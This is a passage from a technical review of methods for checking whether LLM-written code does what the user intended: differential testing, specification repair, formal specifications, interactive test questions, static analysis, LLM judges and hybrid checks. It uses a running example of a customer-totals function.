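Valentin and colleagues say that the method never produces false positives, which is true if the task has exactly one correct function, as their theorem assumes. But if one program counts refunds and another ignores them, either could be what the user wants. Their disagreement is still useful because it shows that the request is ambiguous, but it doesn't show that either program is wrong.

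Shared mistakes turn out to be common. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests and their failures are independent, the expected number of shared failures is

*F*₁*F*₂/*T*.

If two programs fail 10 and 20 of 100 tests independently, they should share about 2 failures. The researchers found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce, even between programs from different models. Some tests are harder than others, which would produce shared failures without any shared misunderstanding. The researchers analyzed edge cases separately from ordinary inputs to limit this effect, but probably didn't remove it.

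Nogueira and colleagues also combined programs by majority vote. With five programs, the average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs failed independently. With programs from a single model, it was below 30% of the expected gain. Knight and Leveson found a similar pattern in an earlier experiment, where human programmers who worked separately often made errors on the same inputs. Voting is more vulnerable to shared mistakes than a search for disagreement, because it fails when most of the programs are wrong in the same way. Systems that rank candidate programs by consensus have the same weakness.

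The all-or-nothing results in *DevIntent* are another reason to expect shared mistakes. If the solutions to a problem all break a hidden requirement in the same way, comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

### Comparing programs with behavior predicted from the request

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *BeSpec* by comparing programs with predictions as well as with each other. In their system, a model divides the request into obligations and predicts how a correct program would behave. The predictions are short executable checks, for instance that the output is always YES or NO, so the model doesn't need to know the full answer for every input. The system then runs up to 20 candidate programs on the same inputs and looks for behavior that conflicts with a prediction.

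In one example, a player may erase a number from a list if it is not divisible by its position plus one, and the program has to determine whether the player can erase the whole list. For `[1,3]`, the player can erase the 1 because it is not divisible by 2. If the 3 then moves to position 1, the player can erase it too, because 3 is not divisible by 2. If it stays at position 2, the player can't erase it, because 3 is divisible by 3. The request doesn't specify whether the remaining numbers move up. BeSpec predicts that they do, finds candidates that behave otherwise, and adds the missing rule to the specification.

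A conflict can also mean that the prediction is wrong, so the system first checks whether the request requires the predicted behavior. It looks for a public example that shows the required behavior. If there is none, it looks for agreement among the candidates that pass all the public examples. If neither helps, an LLM judge compares the competing behaviors with the original request. The system then decides whether the conflict comes from the specification or from an ordinary programming error. It rewrites the specification only if the specification is at fault, and then generates new programs from it, for up to three rounds.

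BeSpec solved an average of 44.0% of problems with Qwen3-Coder across six test settings, compared with 35.6% for the best rival method. With the stronger GPT-5 mini, the averages were 70.6% and 64.6%. Part of the gain comes from having many programs to choose from. On a sample of 40 problems per model, Xu and colleagues generated 20 programs and took a majority vote without changing the specification. The success rate was 24.6% lower than BeSpec's with Qwen3-Coder but only 4.7% lower with GPT-5 mini. Clarifying the specification therefore seems to help less when the model is stronger, at least on contest problems, which usually have one right answer.

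In the same sample, the researchers checked predictions that BeSpec had accepted as required. Of those they could check, none of 88 was wrong for GPT-5 mini, but 8 of 83 were wrong for Qwen3-Coder and 23 of 104 for GLM-4.7-Flash. Across the 120 runs, they found 55 improvements to specifications and 12 harmful changes. Most of the harmful changes came from later steps, where the system added a false rule or deleted a correct one. Only one run with a harmful change involved a prediction that the researchers had found to be wrong.

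In 10 of the 120 runs, all the candidate programs reflected the same misreading of the request. A public example exposed the error every time, so correcting it depended on someone having supplied the right answer for a useful input. Without such an example, BeSpec might still predict the right behavior, but it bases its predictions on the same request that led to the misreading. For the customer function, it could detect that the treatment of refunds is unclear and write a rule for them, which would make the specification more precise without giving the user a say in the rule.

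### Formal specifications

A formal specification defines in logic which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct for them. If the programming language supports verification, a verifier can then try to prove that the program gives a correct output for every valid input. A successful proof removes the risk that the program violates the specification on an untested input, but the specification itself may not match what the developer intended.

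*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the first position of a number in a sorted list. One candidate specification requires only that the number be at the returned position. For the number 20 in `[10,20,20,20,30]`, counting positions from 0, it accepts position 3 although the right answer is 1. A verifier could therefore prove that a program meets this specification even if the program returns the wrong position.

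To measure how often models make such errors, the researchers turned 581 problems from the programming contest site Codeforces into specification-writing tasks for Verus, a verifier for Rust code. They extended Verus to run specifications on concrete cases. A specification had to accept valid inputs and correct outputs, and reject invalid inputs and wrong outputs. Many of the cases came from "hacks", inputs that contestants wrote to break each other's programs. Hacks are useful because they target mistakes in programs that had already passed the official tests.

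Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test case for 77.8% of the problems. GPT-5.3-Codex managed 57.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 managed 51.1%, and the open-weight models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%. Some of the failures, especially among the open-weight models, were mistakes in writing Verus rather than misunderstandings of the request. But GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% if the test cases had checked only that its specifications accepted what they should. Nearly a fifth of its specifications passed that check but also accepted something they should have rejected.

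Writing a correct program did not guarantee a correct specification. GPT-5.3-Codex could solve 153 of 187 problems in Python even though it had written a faulty specification for each of them. One possible reason is that a program only has to produce a right answer, while a specification also has to exclude all the wrong ones.

A language model is also an unreliable check on these specifications. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 specifications that it had written and that concrete test cases had rejected. It accepted 49 (25.7%). A different model might be a better judge than the one that made the mistakes, but the 191 include only the faults that the test cases caught, and the judge may have missed others. The researchers acknowledge that a finite set of tests cannot rule out every error, so tests can miss faults in a specification as well as in code.

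### Asking the user

The remaining option is to ask the person who made the request. TiCoder, a system from Microsoft Research and its collaborators, does this with tests. It has a model write several programs and several tests for the same request, and runs every test on every program. It then shows the user one test at a time, and the user marks it as right, wrong or undefined, meaning the function need not handle that input. TiCoder discards programs that fail an approved test or pass a rejected one.

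TiCoder chooses its questions by how evenly a test divides the programs. If *G*⁺ is the set of programs that pass a test and *G*⁻ the set of those that fail, the test's score is

min(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|) / max(|*G*⁺|, |*G*⁻|).

Suppose that five of ten programs for the customer request count refunds and five ignore them. A test in which Ana pays 150, gets 80 back and still appears in the result gets the highest possible score, 1, so the user is likely to see it. Either answer eliminates half of the programs and settles whether refunds count, which the request left open. If all ten programs ignore refunds, however, the test scores 0 and goes to the bottom of the list. TiCoder can therefore fail to ask about misreadings that all the programs share.

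Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder on 15 programmers, who each did three small tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions, or say that there was none. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder, 84% when they first approved or rejected two tests, and 64% when they had to supply the tests' expected outputs themselves. The difference between 64% and 40% was not statistically significant. Part of the improvement may come from having fewer programs to choose from, since correct answers about the tests eliminated one or two of the wrong ones in advance.

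Answering the questions did not slow participants down. They averaged 328 seconds per task without TiCoder, 284 when they judged tests and 254 when they supplied outputs, though these differences could be due to chance. Participants also reported less mental effort with TiCoder, with average scores of 28.0 and 29.5 out of 100 for its two versions, compared with 45.5 without it. Answering a question about a concrete example was apparently easier than reading five similar programs to find how they differed.

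A careless answer can do more harm than no answer. If the user approves a wrong test, TiCoder discards every correct program, and all the programs that remain share the user's mistake. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that this makes the option to skip a question important. Their larger experiment simulated the user with a reference solution, so the simulated user never made a mistake. There, a single approve-or-reject question raised GPT-4-32k's success rate on MBPP from 67.1% to 81.6%, and four more questions raised it only to 83.7%. The researchers describe these gains as an upper bound on what real users would achieve.

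The number of questions also depends on how good the tests are. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), which introduced TiCoder, reports an average of 1.7 questions on MBPP and 1.5 on HumanEval before the system proposed a test that matched the intent. For about 13% of the MBPP problems, the system proposed no such test within ten questions.

All of these tasks were short functions with simple inputs and outputs. In a larger program, a test might involve a database or several components, and the user could struggle to understand what it checks. There would also be more unclear points to ask about, and Lahiri notes that generating enough alternative programs to find them takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code. Lahiri suggests ordering the questions by how many bugs their answers are likely to prevent, but lists how to estimate this as an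 open problem.

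## What can be learned from reading the code without running it?

Static analysis doesn't depend on choosing the right inputs, but it still needs a description of what the code should do. Rule-based tools apply the same rules to every program, whatever the user asked for. Language models can read the request alongside the code, but they sometimes reject correct programs and accept wrong ones.

### What rule-based tools can find

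A rule-based tool usually first parses the code into a syntax tree, which records the code's structure. In the tree for the customer function, the loop contains an `if`, which contains a comparison between `amount` and 100. A linter, which looks for suspicious or untidy code, searches the tree for known patterns, such as a variable the program never uses. Data-flow analysis also traces where each value comes from and where it goes.

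Data flow is enough to find the in-place sort, because `orders` goes from the caller to `sort` and no line copies it first. If the function had begun with `orders = sorted(orders)`, the name would refer to a new list and the caller's list would be unchanged. To distinguish the two versions, the analyzer needs a description of what `sort` does and must infer that `orders` is a list, because the code doesn't declare its type. Someone also has to specify that the change is wrong, since many functions are meant to modify their input.

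The code gives weaker evidence of the totals defect. The words "in total" require the function to combine amounts that belong to the same customer, but the code uses each amount only in a single comparison, so the combining step is missing. An analyzer could notice this only if it had a list of the required steps, and even then it could be wrong. A library function might do the addition internally, and code that contains an addition might add the wrong values.

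A wrong threshold doesn't change the code's structure. If the model had written 1,000 instead of 100, the syntax tree would have the same shape and the values would follow the same paths. *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements* (Zhou, Towey and Chen, 2026) gives the similar example of a program that adds two numbers when it should multiply them. A rule could check that the threshold is 100, but that number would have to come from the request, and writing such a rule for every requirement would amount to writing a specification.

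In *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Kwon (2026) tried two common tools on five files from open-source AI agents. A quality engineer had already listed eight problems in the files, three of them in a text document. Semgrep, which searches for code patterns, reported nothing in the four code files. Ruff, a Python linter, flagged one of the listed problems, an `except Exception` clause that catches almost any error. But Ruff flags that clause wherever it appears, and it did not identify the harm in this case, which was that the caller could not tell a failure from a genuine refusal of permission.

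Semgrep also failed to flag a check for negative values on the result of a formula that is always positive. An analyzer that tracks the possible range of each value might have caught this, and Kwon accepts that custom rules could cover some of the other problems. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that security analyzers flagged at most 5.6% of the working but insecure programs in one benchmark.

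### Style and complexity in 65,663 programs

Rule-based tools also measure style, complexity and maintainability. These measures would be useful here if wrong programs scored differently from right ones. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) looked for such differences in 65,663 Python programs that 73 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. The programs were the first of each model's ten answers to each problem.

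They used three tools. Pylint 3.3.5 is a linter that sorts its findings into conventions, refactoring suggestions, warnings and errors. Radon 6.0.1 measures length and complexity, including cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code and so increases with each `if` or loop. SonarQube 10.4 counts maintainability, reliability and security issues.

None of the measures cleanly separated programs that passed the tests from those that failed. Among Pylint's findings, those about conventions, which largely concern layout, naming and documentation, separated the two groups best. Errors and warnings separated them less well, even though they sound more relevant. Passing programs had better maintainability scores on average, but they were also longer.

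Huang and colleagues suggest that some failing programs are short because they are unfinished. Even so, length is a poor guide to correctness. In their data on the best model from each of ten organizations, eight models wrote passing programs for hard tasks that were shorter on average than all their programs for those tasks. DeepSeek-R1's programs, for example, averaged 47.8 lines of code, while those that passed averaged 42.1. The overall difference in length between passing and failing programs may therefore come partly from differences between models.

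A longer program also gives a tool more places to find something. To allow for this, the researchers calculated the number of findings per 100 lines:

density = 100 × (total findings) / (total lines of code).

Both totals cover all of a model's programs at one level of difficulty. For Qwen3-235B-A22B's passing programs, the average number of Pylint findings per program rises from 5.19 on easy tasks to 13.87 on hard ones, but the density falls from 45.68 to 33.78. The programs for hard tasks have more findings because they are more than three times as long.

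Even adjusted for code length, the number of findings doesn't measure correctness. Among programs that passed their tests on hard tasks, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's had 127 findings per 100 lines and o3's had 27. The relationship between a model's accuracy and the traits of its code also depends on the benchmark. On LiveCodeBench, more accurate models tended to write longer and more complex code. When the researchers repeated the analysis on HumanEval with 29 models, this tendency was weaker, and higher accuracy more often went with fewer warnings and errors.

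Style and complexity scores are not evidence of semantic alignment because the tools that compute them don't take the request as input. The customer function would get the same scores if the user had asked for something else, or if its threshold were changed from 100 to 1,000. The version that is just `return ["Ana"]` would score well on complexity, though anyone who read it would see that it only fits the test.

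The study also can't show whether false passes look different from other passing programs. It counts any program that passes LiveCodeBench's tests as correct, so it groups false passes with programs that are actually correct.

### Checking code against written requirements

A language model can compare the code with what the user wrote. Ponnusamy (2025), in *Bridging LLM-Generated Code and Requirements*, tried an indirect way of doing this. A model wrote code for a requirement and then reconstructed the requirement from the code. A formula compared the reconstruction with the original:

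score = 0.7 × semantic similarity + 0.1 × BLEU + 0.2 × completeness.

Semantic similarity compares numerical representations of the two texts' meanings, BLEU measures how many word sequences they share, and completeness penalizes missing or extra keywords. A program that calculated the area of a circle scored 0.62, partly because the words "create" and "give" were missing from the reconstruction.

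Ponnusamy did not compare the scores with test results or human judgments, so it is unclear whether they measure anything about the code beyond the wording of its description. An accurate description of the customer function might be "return the names of customers with an order above 100, each once, in alphabetical order". This would probably score high because it is so close to the request, even though the main rule is wrong. *claimcheck* (2026) applies a similar idea to formal specifications, but uses an LLM instead of a formula to judge whether the description agrees with the requirement. A different model writes the description without seeing the requirement, so it can't simply repeat the requirement's wording.

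*SA-Bench* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead checks one obligation at a time in code that AI agents write to reproduce machine-learning papers. The researchers judge the code without running it because papers don't come with tests for such code, and the final results can vary with random choices and the available computing power.

The first step is to break 30 papers into claims about what the code must do. A filter removes passages that need no code, such as theory. Three AI agents then extract claims about numerical values, methods and experimental procedures, reading one to three sections at a time. A merging step removes duplicates and adds claims about the order of steps. Human reviewers check every claim. They rejected about 17% and revised many others, for instance where an agent had mistaken a reported result for an instruction.

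This left 1,491 claims, of which 523 are about numbers, 503 about methods, 300 about experiments and 165 about the order of steps. Each claim should cover a single decision that a reader can check in the code, but some cover several. For example, one claim includes a batch size, the length of training and several settings for generating images.

GPT-5.5 then searches the agent's code for evidence about each claim and gives a score:

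| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The code implements the claim faithfully |
| 0.75 | The core is right, with a minor deviation |
| 0.5 | The main logic is there, but an important step is missing |
| 0.25 | The code replaces the core method with a different one |
| 0 | The code omits or contradicts the claim |

A paper's score is the average of its claims' scores. By the same method, the customer function might get 1 for alphabetical order, 1 for listing each name once, 0.25 for the spending rule and 0 for leaving the input unchanged. The function would average 0.56, although the user would have good reason to reject it. The individual scores are more useful because they show what needs fixing.

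Hu and colleagues tested four models, each with three agent programs. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with PaperCoder, averaged 0.301, and the mean across all combinations was 0.221. The models did best on numerical values (0.290) and worst on experimental procedures (0.160), which often require a whole component rather than a single setting. In 40.8% of the cases that scored 0, the judge found code with relevant names that did something else. Another 16.2% contained only a placeholder.

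Running the code helped some models much more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.150 with a minimal agent and 0.243 with OpenHands, an agent program that runs code and uses the results to revise it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained only 0.005 from the same change.

To test the judge, the researchers checked 200 randomly chosen scores by hand and agreed with about 87% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a method was incomplete (0.5) or missing its core (0.25). This is encouraging, but seeing the judge's scores may have influenced the researchers. The agreement also shows only that they and the judge interpreted the code in the same way, and they could both have missed an error that appears only when the code runs.

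Zhou and colleagues report using a similar approach at the carmaker NIO, on software for a vehicle's Wi-Fi. An AI agent first turns written requirements into rules that code could break. It records contradictory or vague requirements separately instead of guessing what they mean. A second agent searches the code for evidence that the code follows each rule. Both agents use Claude Opus 4.6. The first agent sometimes produced different rules from the same text, even at the setting meant to make its output most consistent. The researchers therefore ran it up to three times and combined the results.

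The method found 75 problems in the requirements among 222 items. One password rule included an example that broke the rule, and nobody had noticed for more than a year. The second agent reported eight failures or uncertain cases in the code, which had already passed its tests. The researchers found no false alarms among those they inspected, and the developers fixed one serious bug.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the method could verify more than half of the requirements that previously only testing could evaluate. They don't give the number of requirements behind this figure or explain how they calculated it. They also didn't measure how many rules the first agent missed or how many violations the second agent missed. The figure therefore shows that the method can judge many requirements, but not how often it is right when it finds that the code meets one.

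One mismatch resembles the refund question. A requirement stated that the Wi-Fi hotspot should switch off when the system was "not in use" but didn't define the phrase. The code checked a few local conditions rather than the state of the whole system. The researchers classed this as a defect in the requirement, not the code.

### Judges that reject correct code

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often LLM judges make mistakes when both the requirement and the right verdict are available. They used more than 700 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, a collection of small programs with known bugs. Five models judged a correct program and a buggy one for each task, using three prompts. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes-or-no verdict, the second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for both, plus a fix if the answer was no.

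The table gives the results for HumanEval. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of buggy programs that it accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
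| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The effect was strongest for GPT-4o, which rejected 35.9% of correct programs on MBPP with the shortest prompt and 87.9% with the longest. An explanation alone had mixed effects, and slightly reduced the rejection rate for Gemini and Mistral. The exact numbers are uncertain, because elsewhere in the study Jin and Chen give 46.0% instead of 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the longest prompt. The models are several generations old, so newer ones may do better.

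These results don't show that careful reasoning makes judges worse. The longer prompts required the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. The longest prompt also required further work only if the answer was no, which may have suggested that the code had a fault.

The researchers classified 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48.2%, the model claimed that the logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In 14.1%, it added a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it claimed an error at a boundary, such as using `<` instead of `≤`, and in 11.7% it misread the task. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Some of the rejections may have been reasonable, since a task can have several valid interpretations and the researchers counted only the reference program as correct.

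Such a judge would produce many false alarms if it checked code that had already passed its tests. Suppose 11 of every 100 passing programs are wrong, in line with the earlier estimate for SWE-bench Verified. At its HumanEval rates, GPT-4o would reject about 11 wrong programs and 23 correct ones with the shortest prompt, and 11 wrong and 65 correct with the longest. The real results could well be worse, because the buggy HumanEval programs contain planted errors, and errors that tests have already missed may be harder to spot.

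A judge can also reject a buggy program without correctly identifying the bug. In one example, a function that should count the digits of a number stopped its loop when the number reached 12 instead of 0. The model correctly predicted that the function would return wrong results but described the problem as missing logic, when only one value was wrong. When GPT-4o correctly rejected a HumanEval program, its explanation matched the symptom 98.2% of the time but the type of bug only 59.1% of the time. GPT-4o also graded these explanations, so the percentages are approximate. Still, a model given the requirement can at least detect a wrong value, which a rule-based tool cannot find from the code's structure.

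### Judges that miss real violations

Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces*, found the opposite tendency. They gave 14 models 500 tasks, each pairing a C program with a property it should have, such as memory safety, always finishing, or never producing a number too large to store. Exactly half of the programs violated their property, according to formal verification tools.

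In one run, the models missed 1,069 violations and raised 148 false alarms. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, recognizing 98.3% of the cases where the property held and 92.0% of the violations. Four models found fewer than half of the violations. Violations were harder to find in longer programs. Opus 4.7 found 77.7% of them in programs of 101 to 200 lines. Qwen3-32B found 90.0% in programs of up to 25 lines but only 32.1% in programs of 101 to 200 lines.

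One program repeatedly subtracts 2 from a whole number until it reaches 0. If the number is odd, the loop never ends, because the variable cannot hold negative values and jumps from 1 to a very large odd number instead. Mistral Large 3 identified the jump but still predicted that the number would eventually reach 0.

Bayer and colleagues had Opus 4.7 classify the missed violations. In 44% of them, the model had not considered the input or sequence of steps that caused the problem. In another 27%, it had found the problem but dismissed it. For example, one program wrote 41 bytes into a 40-byte space, and the model called this acceptable because the extra byte probably wouldn't cause a crash. The task was to check whether the program stayed within the space, so the likely effect of the extra byte was irrelevant.

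Judges can miss violations of ordinary requests as well as violations of properties such as memory safety, which are distinct from a user's intent. In *MintEval*, Wang, Wang and He (2026) generated trading strategies as programs, had a language model describe each one in a trader's words, and asked other models to write code from the descriptions. They then ran the new code and the original on the same market data to see whether they took the same positions.

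The researchers also gave an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4, the descriptions of 200 of the strategies and the code that two models had written for them. Of the programs it judged, 175 ran without errors but differed from the original in more than 10% of the time steps when either version held or called for a position. The judge accepted all 175, but it rejected all seven programs that the researchers had paired with the description of a different strategy. Although seven is a small number, the results suggest that the judge could recognize the wrong strategy and still miss faults in code for the right one.

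A typical fault concerned the stop, the price at which the program should close a trade to limit the loss. Some programs recalculated the stop from the current price at every step instead of from the price at the start of the trade. Such code contains every part the description mentions, and the error shows only in how the stop changes over time. Unclear descriptions rather than wrong code may explain some of the 175 differences, as the researchers acknowledge, but probably not all of them.

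Judges of formal specifications can have the same tendency. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-5.3-Codex accepted about a quarter of the faulty specifications in *Verus-SpecGym* and rejected only 26 of the 336 that had passed the concrete test cases.

### Why the errors go in opposite directions

Jin and Chen asked whether a program satisfied a requirement in ordinary language, which left room for almost any objection, including a vague suspicion or a requirement the judge had invented. Bayer and colleagues instead named one property and told the models to answer "OKAY" if it held, even if the code had other problems. To report a violation, a model generally had to find a specific way the program could go wrong, and if it found none, the natural answer was "OKAY".

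The programs also differ. Jin and Chen's tasks are mostly short functions, where a planted bug is often visible in a single line. The C programs came from a competition for verification tools, and their violations may depend on rare inputs or long sequences of steps. The trading programs are also hard to judge by eye, because their behavior can depend on a value they stored much earlier.

No study has given the same models the same programs with both kinds of question, so we can't separate the effects of the prompt, the task and the model. But *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) provides direct evidence that changing the prompt alone can shift a model's main error from rejecting correct programs to accepting wrong ones. In that study, Llama 3.1 8B judged programs without a reference solution. With a strict prompt, it accepted no wrong programs but only 10% of the correct ones. With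 a more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones. Neither prompt made it a useful judge, and a small model may be unusually sensitive to wording.

The same study tested whether several judges could correct each other's mistakes. Even when three stronger judges had to agree, they accepted 16% of wrong programs. Judges therefore miss some of the same errors, much as programs written by different models share some bugs.

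Asking a judge a narrower question may help with some requirements. "Does this function change its input?" has a definite answer for the customer function and gives the judge little reason to consider anything else. The broader question "Does this function do what the user asked?" could reveal both defects, but it might also lead a judge to reject a repaired version for how it handles refunds, which the request doesn't mention. However, a judge that answers only narrow questions will miss any requirement that nobody turned into a question.

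Longer instructions don't reliably help either. Kwon compared a detailed review procedure of about 54 kilobytes with a single sentence asking for defects, in 184 reviews by Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. When partial matches counted, reviews using the detailed procedure found 7.3 percentage points fewer of the 16 known problems (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 14.6). When only full matches counted, the difference between the prompts could have been due to chance, but Opus, the larger model, found 16.7 points more than Haiku. Because the detailed procedure was both longer and more structured, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of structure.

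## How are static and dynamic analysis combined into one judgement?

When a language model reports a fault in a program that passes all its tests, either the tests missed the fault or the model is wrong. A hybrid check needs a way to decide which. Existing designs differ mainly in how each kind of evidence affects the other.

### Four designs

In one design, static analysis chooses the inputs, and the verdict comes entirely from running the program on them. A common way to choose them is symbolic execution, which treats the inputs as unknowns, follows each path through the code and collects the conditions for taking it. A solver then finds values that meet those conditions. In the customer function, the path that adds a name to the result requires an amount above 100 and a name that is not yet in the list. The solver might return an order of 101 for this path and an order of 100 for the path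 that skips the name, a boundary that random inputs could easily miss.

But the tool takes its paths from the code it is checking. The customer function never adds amounts together, so it has no branch for customers whose small orders total more than 100. Symbolic execution could cover every branch without testing a customer who has two orders of 60. Missing steps like this may be one reason program slicing helped so little in *SWE-ABS*. Some of the test inputs need to come from the request.

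A tester can also run the code to check warnings from static analysis. If an analyzer warns of a division by zero and the tester finds an input that causes one, the warning is right. Failing to find such an input is weaker evidence against the warning, because the tester may have tried the wrong ones. To dismiss the warning with certainty, the tester would have to try every input or prove that the divisor is never zero.

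Running the code could filter out many mistakes by LLM judges, which often reject correct programs without naming an input that fails. The tester can ask for such an input and try it. If the program gives the right result, the complaint was mistaken. However, the run only checks the judge's prediction of what the program will do. Suppose a judge rejects a function for not subtracting refunds, although the request doesn't mention them. It gives the example of a customer who paid 150 and got 80 back, and correctly predicts that the function will return that customer. The run confirms the prediction, but it doesn't show that the developer wanted refunds subtracted.

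A scoring design turns static and dynamic evidence into numbers and combines them. It always produces a result, and it can rank hundreds of candidate programs. But good marks on some requirements can hide a failure on another, as in the customer function's average on *SA-Bench*'s scale.

The most detailed design avoids this by judging each obligation separately. The tester lists the obligations in the request and gives each one a static verdict from reading the code and a dynamic verdict from running it. One confirmed violation is enough to reject the program, however well it does on the rest. If the verdicts conflict, the tester looks for a better input or rereads the request. If the request doesn't resolve the conflict, the tester asks the developer.

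### The customer function, one obligation at a time

The customer request contains four obligations, and the refund question adds a fifth row to the table.

| Obligation | Reading the code | Running the code | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include exactly the customers who spent more than 100 in total | Nothing adds a customer's amounts | Two orders of 60 from Ana give `[]` | Violated |
| List each name once | The code checks `names` before adding a name | Two orders of 150 from Ana give `["Ana"]` | No violation found |
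| Use alphabetical order | The code sorts the orders by name first | Orders of 150 from Bo, then Ana, give `["Ana", "Bo"]` | No violation found |
| Leave the input unchanged | `orders.sort()` rearranges the caller's list | The list differs after the call | Violated |
| Treat refunds as the user wants | The request has no rule | Ana's 150 and −80 give `["Ana"]` | Ask the developer |

Reading the code first makes the in-place sort easy to test. The test has to start from a list that is out of order and look at it again after the call:

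```python
orders = [("Bo", 40), ("Ana", 150)]
before = list(orders)
big_spenders(orders)
assert orders == before
```

The assertion fails because Ana's order now comes first. It would have passed with the original test's input, which was already sorted. It would also have passed if the second line had been `before = orders`, because both names would then refer to the same list and the test would compare that list with itself.

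For the totals defect, running the function gives stronger evidence than reading it, because in a larger program another function might add up each customer's orders beforehand. Running it on `[("Ana", 60), ("Ana", 60)]` removes that doubt, because it returns an empty list even though Ana has spent 120. The expected result follows from the words "in total". The static finding still helps with the repair because it locates the faulty comparison, which the empty list does not.

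The two favorable verdicts are less reliable. Python sorts capital letters before lower-case ones, so the function would list "Zoe" before "ana". A reader who sees a call to `sort` may not think of this, and a test with only capitalized names can't reveal it. The static and dynamic verdicts would agree, but a user whose names are inconsistently capitalized would probably still be unhappy with the result.

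Neither static nor dynamic analysis can determine whether the result for refunds is right, so the tester has to ask the developer, preferably with a concrete example such as "Ana pays 150 and gets 80 back. Should she be in the list?" The answer then becomes an obligation with its own test.

After a repair, the tester needs to recheck every obligation, because one line of code can serve several of them. Deleting `orders.sort()` would protect the input but lose the alphabetical order. This version repairs both defects:

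```python
def big_spenders(orders):
    totals = {}
    for name, amount in orders:
        totals[name] = totals.get(name, 0) + amount
    return sorted(name for name in totals if totals[name] > 100)
```

It also counts refunds, so it now leaves Ana out in the refund example. A tester who reran only the two failed tests would not notice the change.

### When the plan, the code and the tests share a mistake

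In the customer example, a careful reader worked out the obligations and the tests. An automated system would leave this to a language model, which may also have written the code. *Passing Tests, Missing Semantics* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied such a system on 30 tasks from TPC-DS, a standard set of database queries about a retailer's sales. The tasks involve combining and summarizing tables of data.

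For each query, one researcher described the required tables, filters, calculations and output in English, and another checked the description. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the description and the names and types of the input columns, then wrote a plan, a program and a set of tests. It did not receive the original query or the query's stored result, which served as the reference solution.

The researchers then compared three procedures. In the simplest, the model's first attempt was final. In the second, the model saw which tests had failed and could revise the program up to twice. It was supposed to change the tests only for technical repairs, such as fixing an import or the sample data.

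The third procedure, PlanAudit, added a static audit. The model extracted obligations from the description, labeled how well the description supported each one, and used the column names and types to resolve ambiguities. It then read the plan, the program and the tests, and labeled each obligation as covered, partly covered, absent or contradicted. It turned these labels into advice, revised the plan, program and tests, then reran the tests, for up to two rounds.

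| Result over 30 tasks | First attempt | Revision from failed tests | PlanAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed their tests | 22 | 29 | 30 |
| Outputs that matched the reference | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score for obligations met by the code | 76.73% | 79.07% | 81.01% |
| Mean score for obligations covered by the tests | 81.25% | 84.75% | 87.70% |

With PlanAudit, all 30 programs passed their tests, but none produced the reference output. Most of the improvement in test results didn't need the audit, since 29 programs already passed after being revised from failed tests alone. One of the 30 passing programs crashed when the researchers ran it on the full data.

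The zeros look worse than they are, because a match required the same column names and number types as well as the same values. The researchers sorted the 30 PlanAudit mismatches by main category, and 18 fell under column names ("aliases") or numerical precision, which the description did not fully determine. In one task, for example, the model's program and tests used the column name `total_sales`, while the reference used `sum(sales)`, which nobody could have inferred from the description. Another 11 mismatches concerned requirements that the model could have inferred, and the last was the crash.

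The column names and number types don't explain most of the failures, however. Liu, Yang and colleagues matched columns by position, converted the numbers to a common type and sorted the rows, and 27 of the 30 outputs still differed from the reference. Two matched once the column names no longer mattered. A third seemed to match, but only because its output had changed between runs. The 18 labels therefore describe the most visible difference in each output, and there were often others. Some of those may also have been impossible to infer, so the number of programs that missed the request is between the 11 clear cases and nearly all 30.

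The references were mostly sound. Rerunning the original queries reproduced 28 of the 30 stored results, and all 77 passing runs on those 28 tasks still failed to match them. In 57 further checks, the comparison program accepted every correct output and rejected every deliberately altered one. These checks show that the comparison worked as designed, but not that each query expressed what a real analyst would want.

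In one mismatch, for example, a program summed a column of price times quantity, while the reference summed unit prices, so the program's monthly sales figure was about 50 times higher. The program passed all 16 of its tests. An analyst who wants monthly sales might well prefer its figure. The figure is an error if the description asked for unit prices, but the size of the discrepancy doesn't show whether it did.

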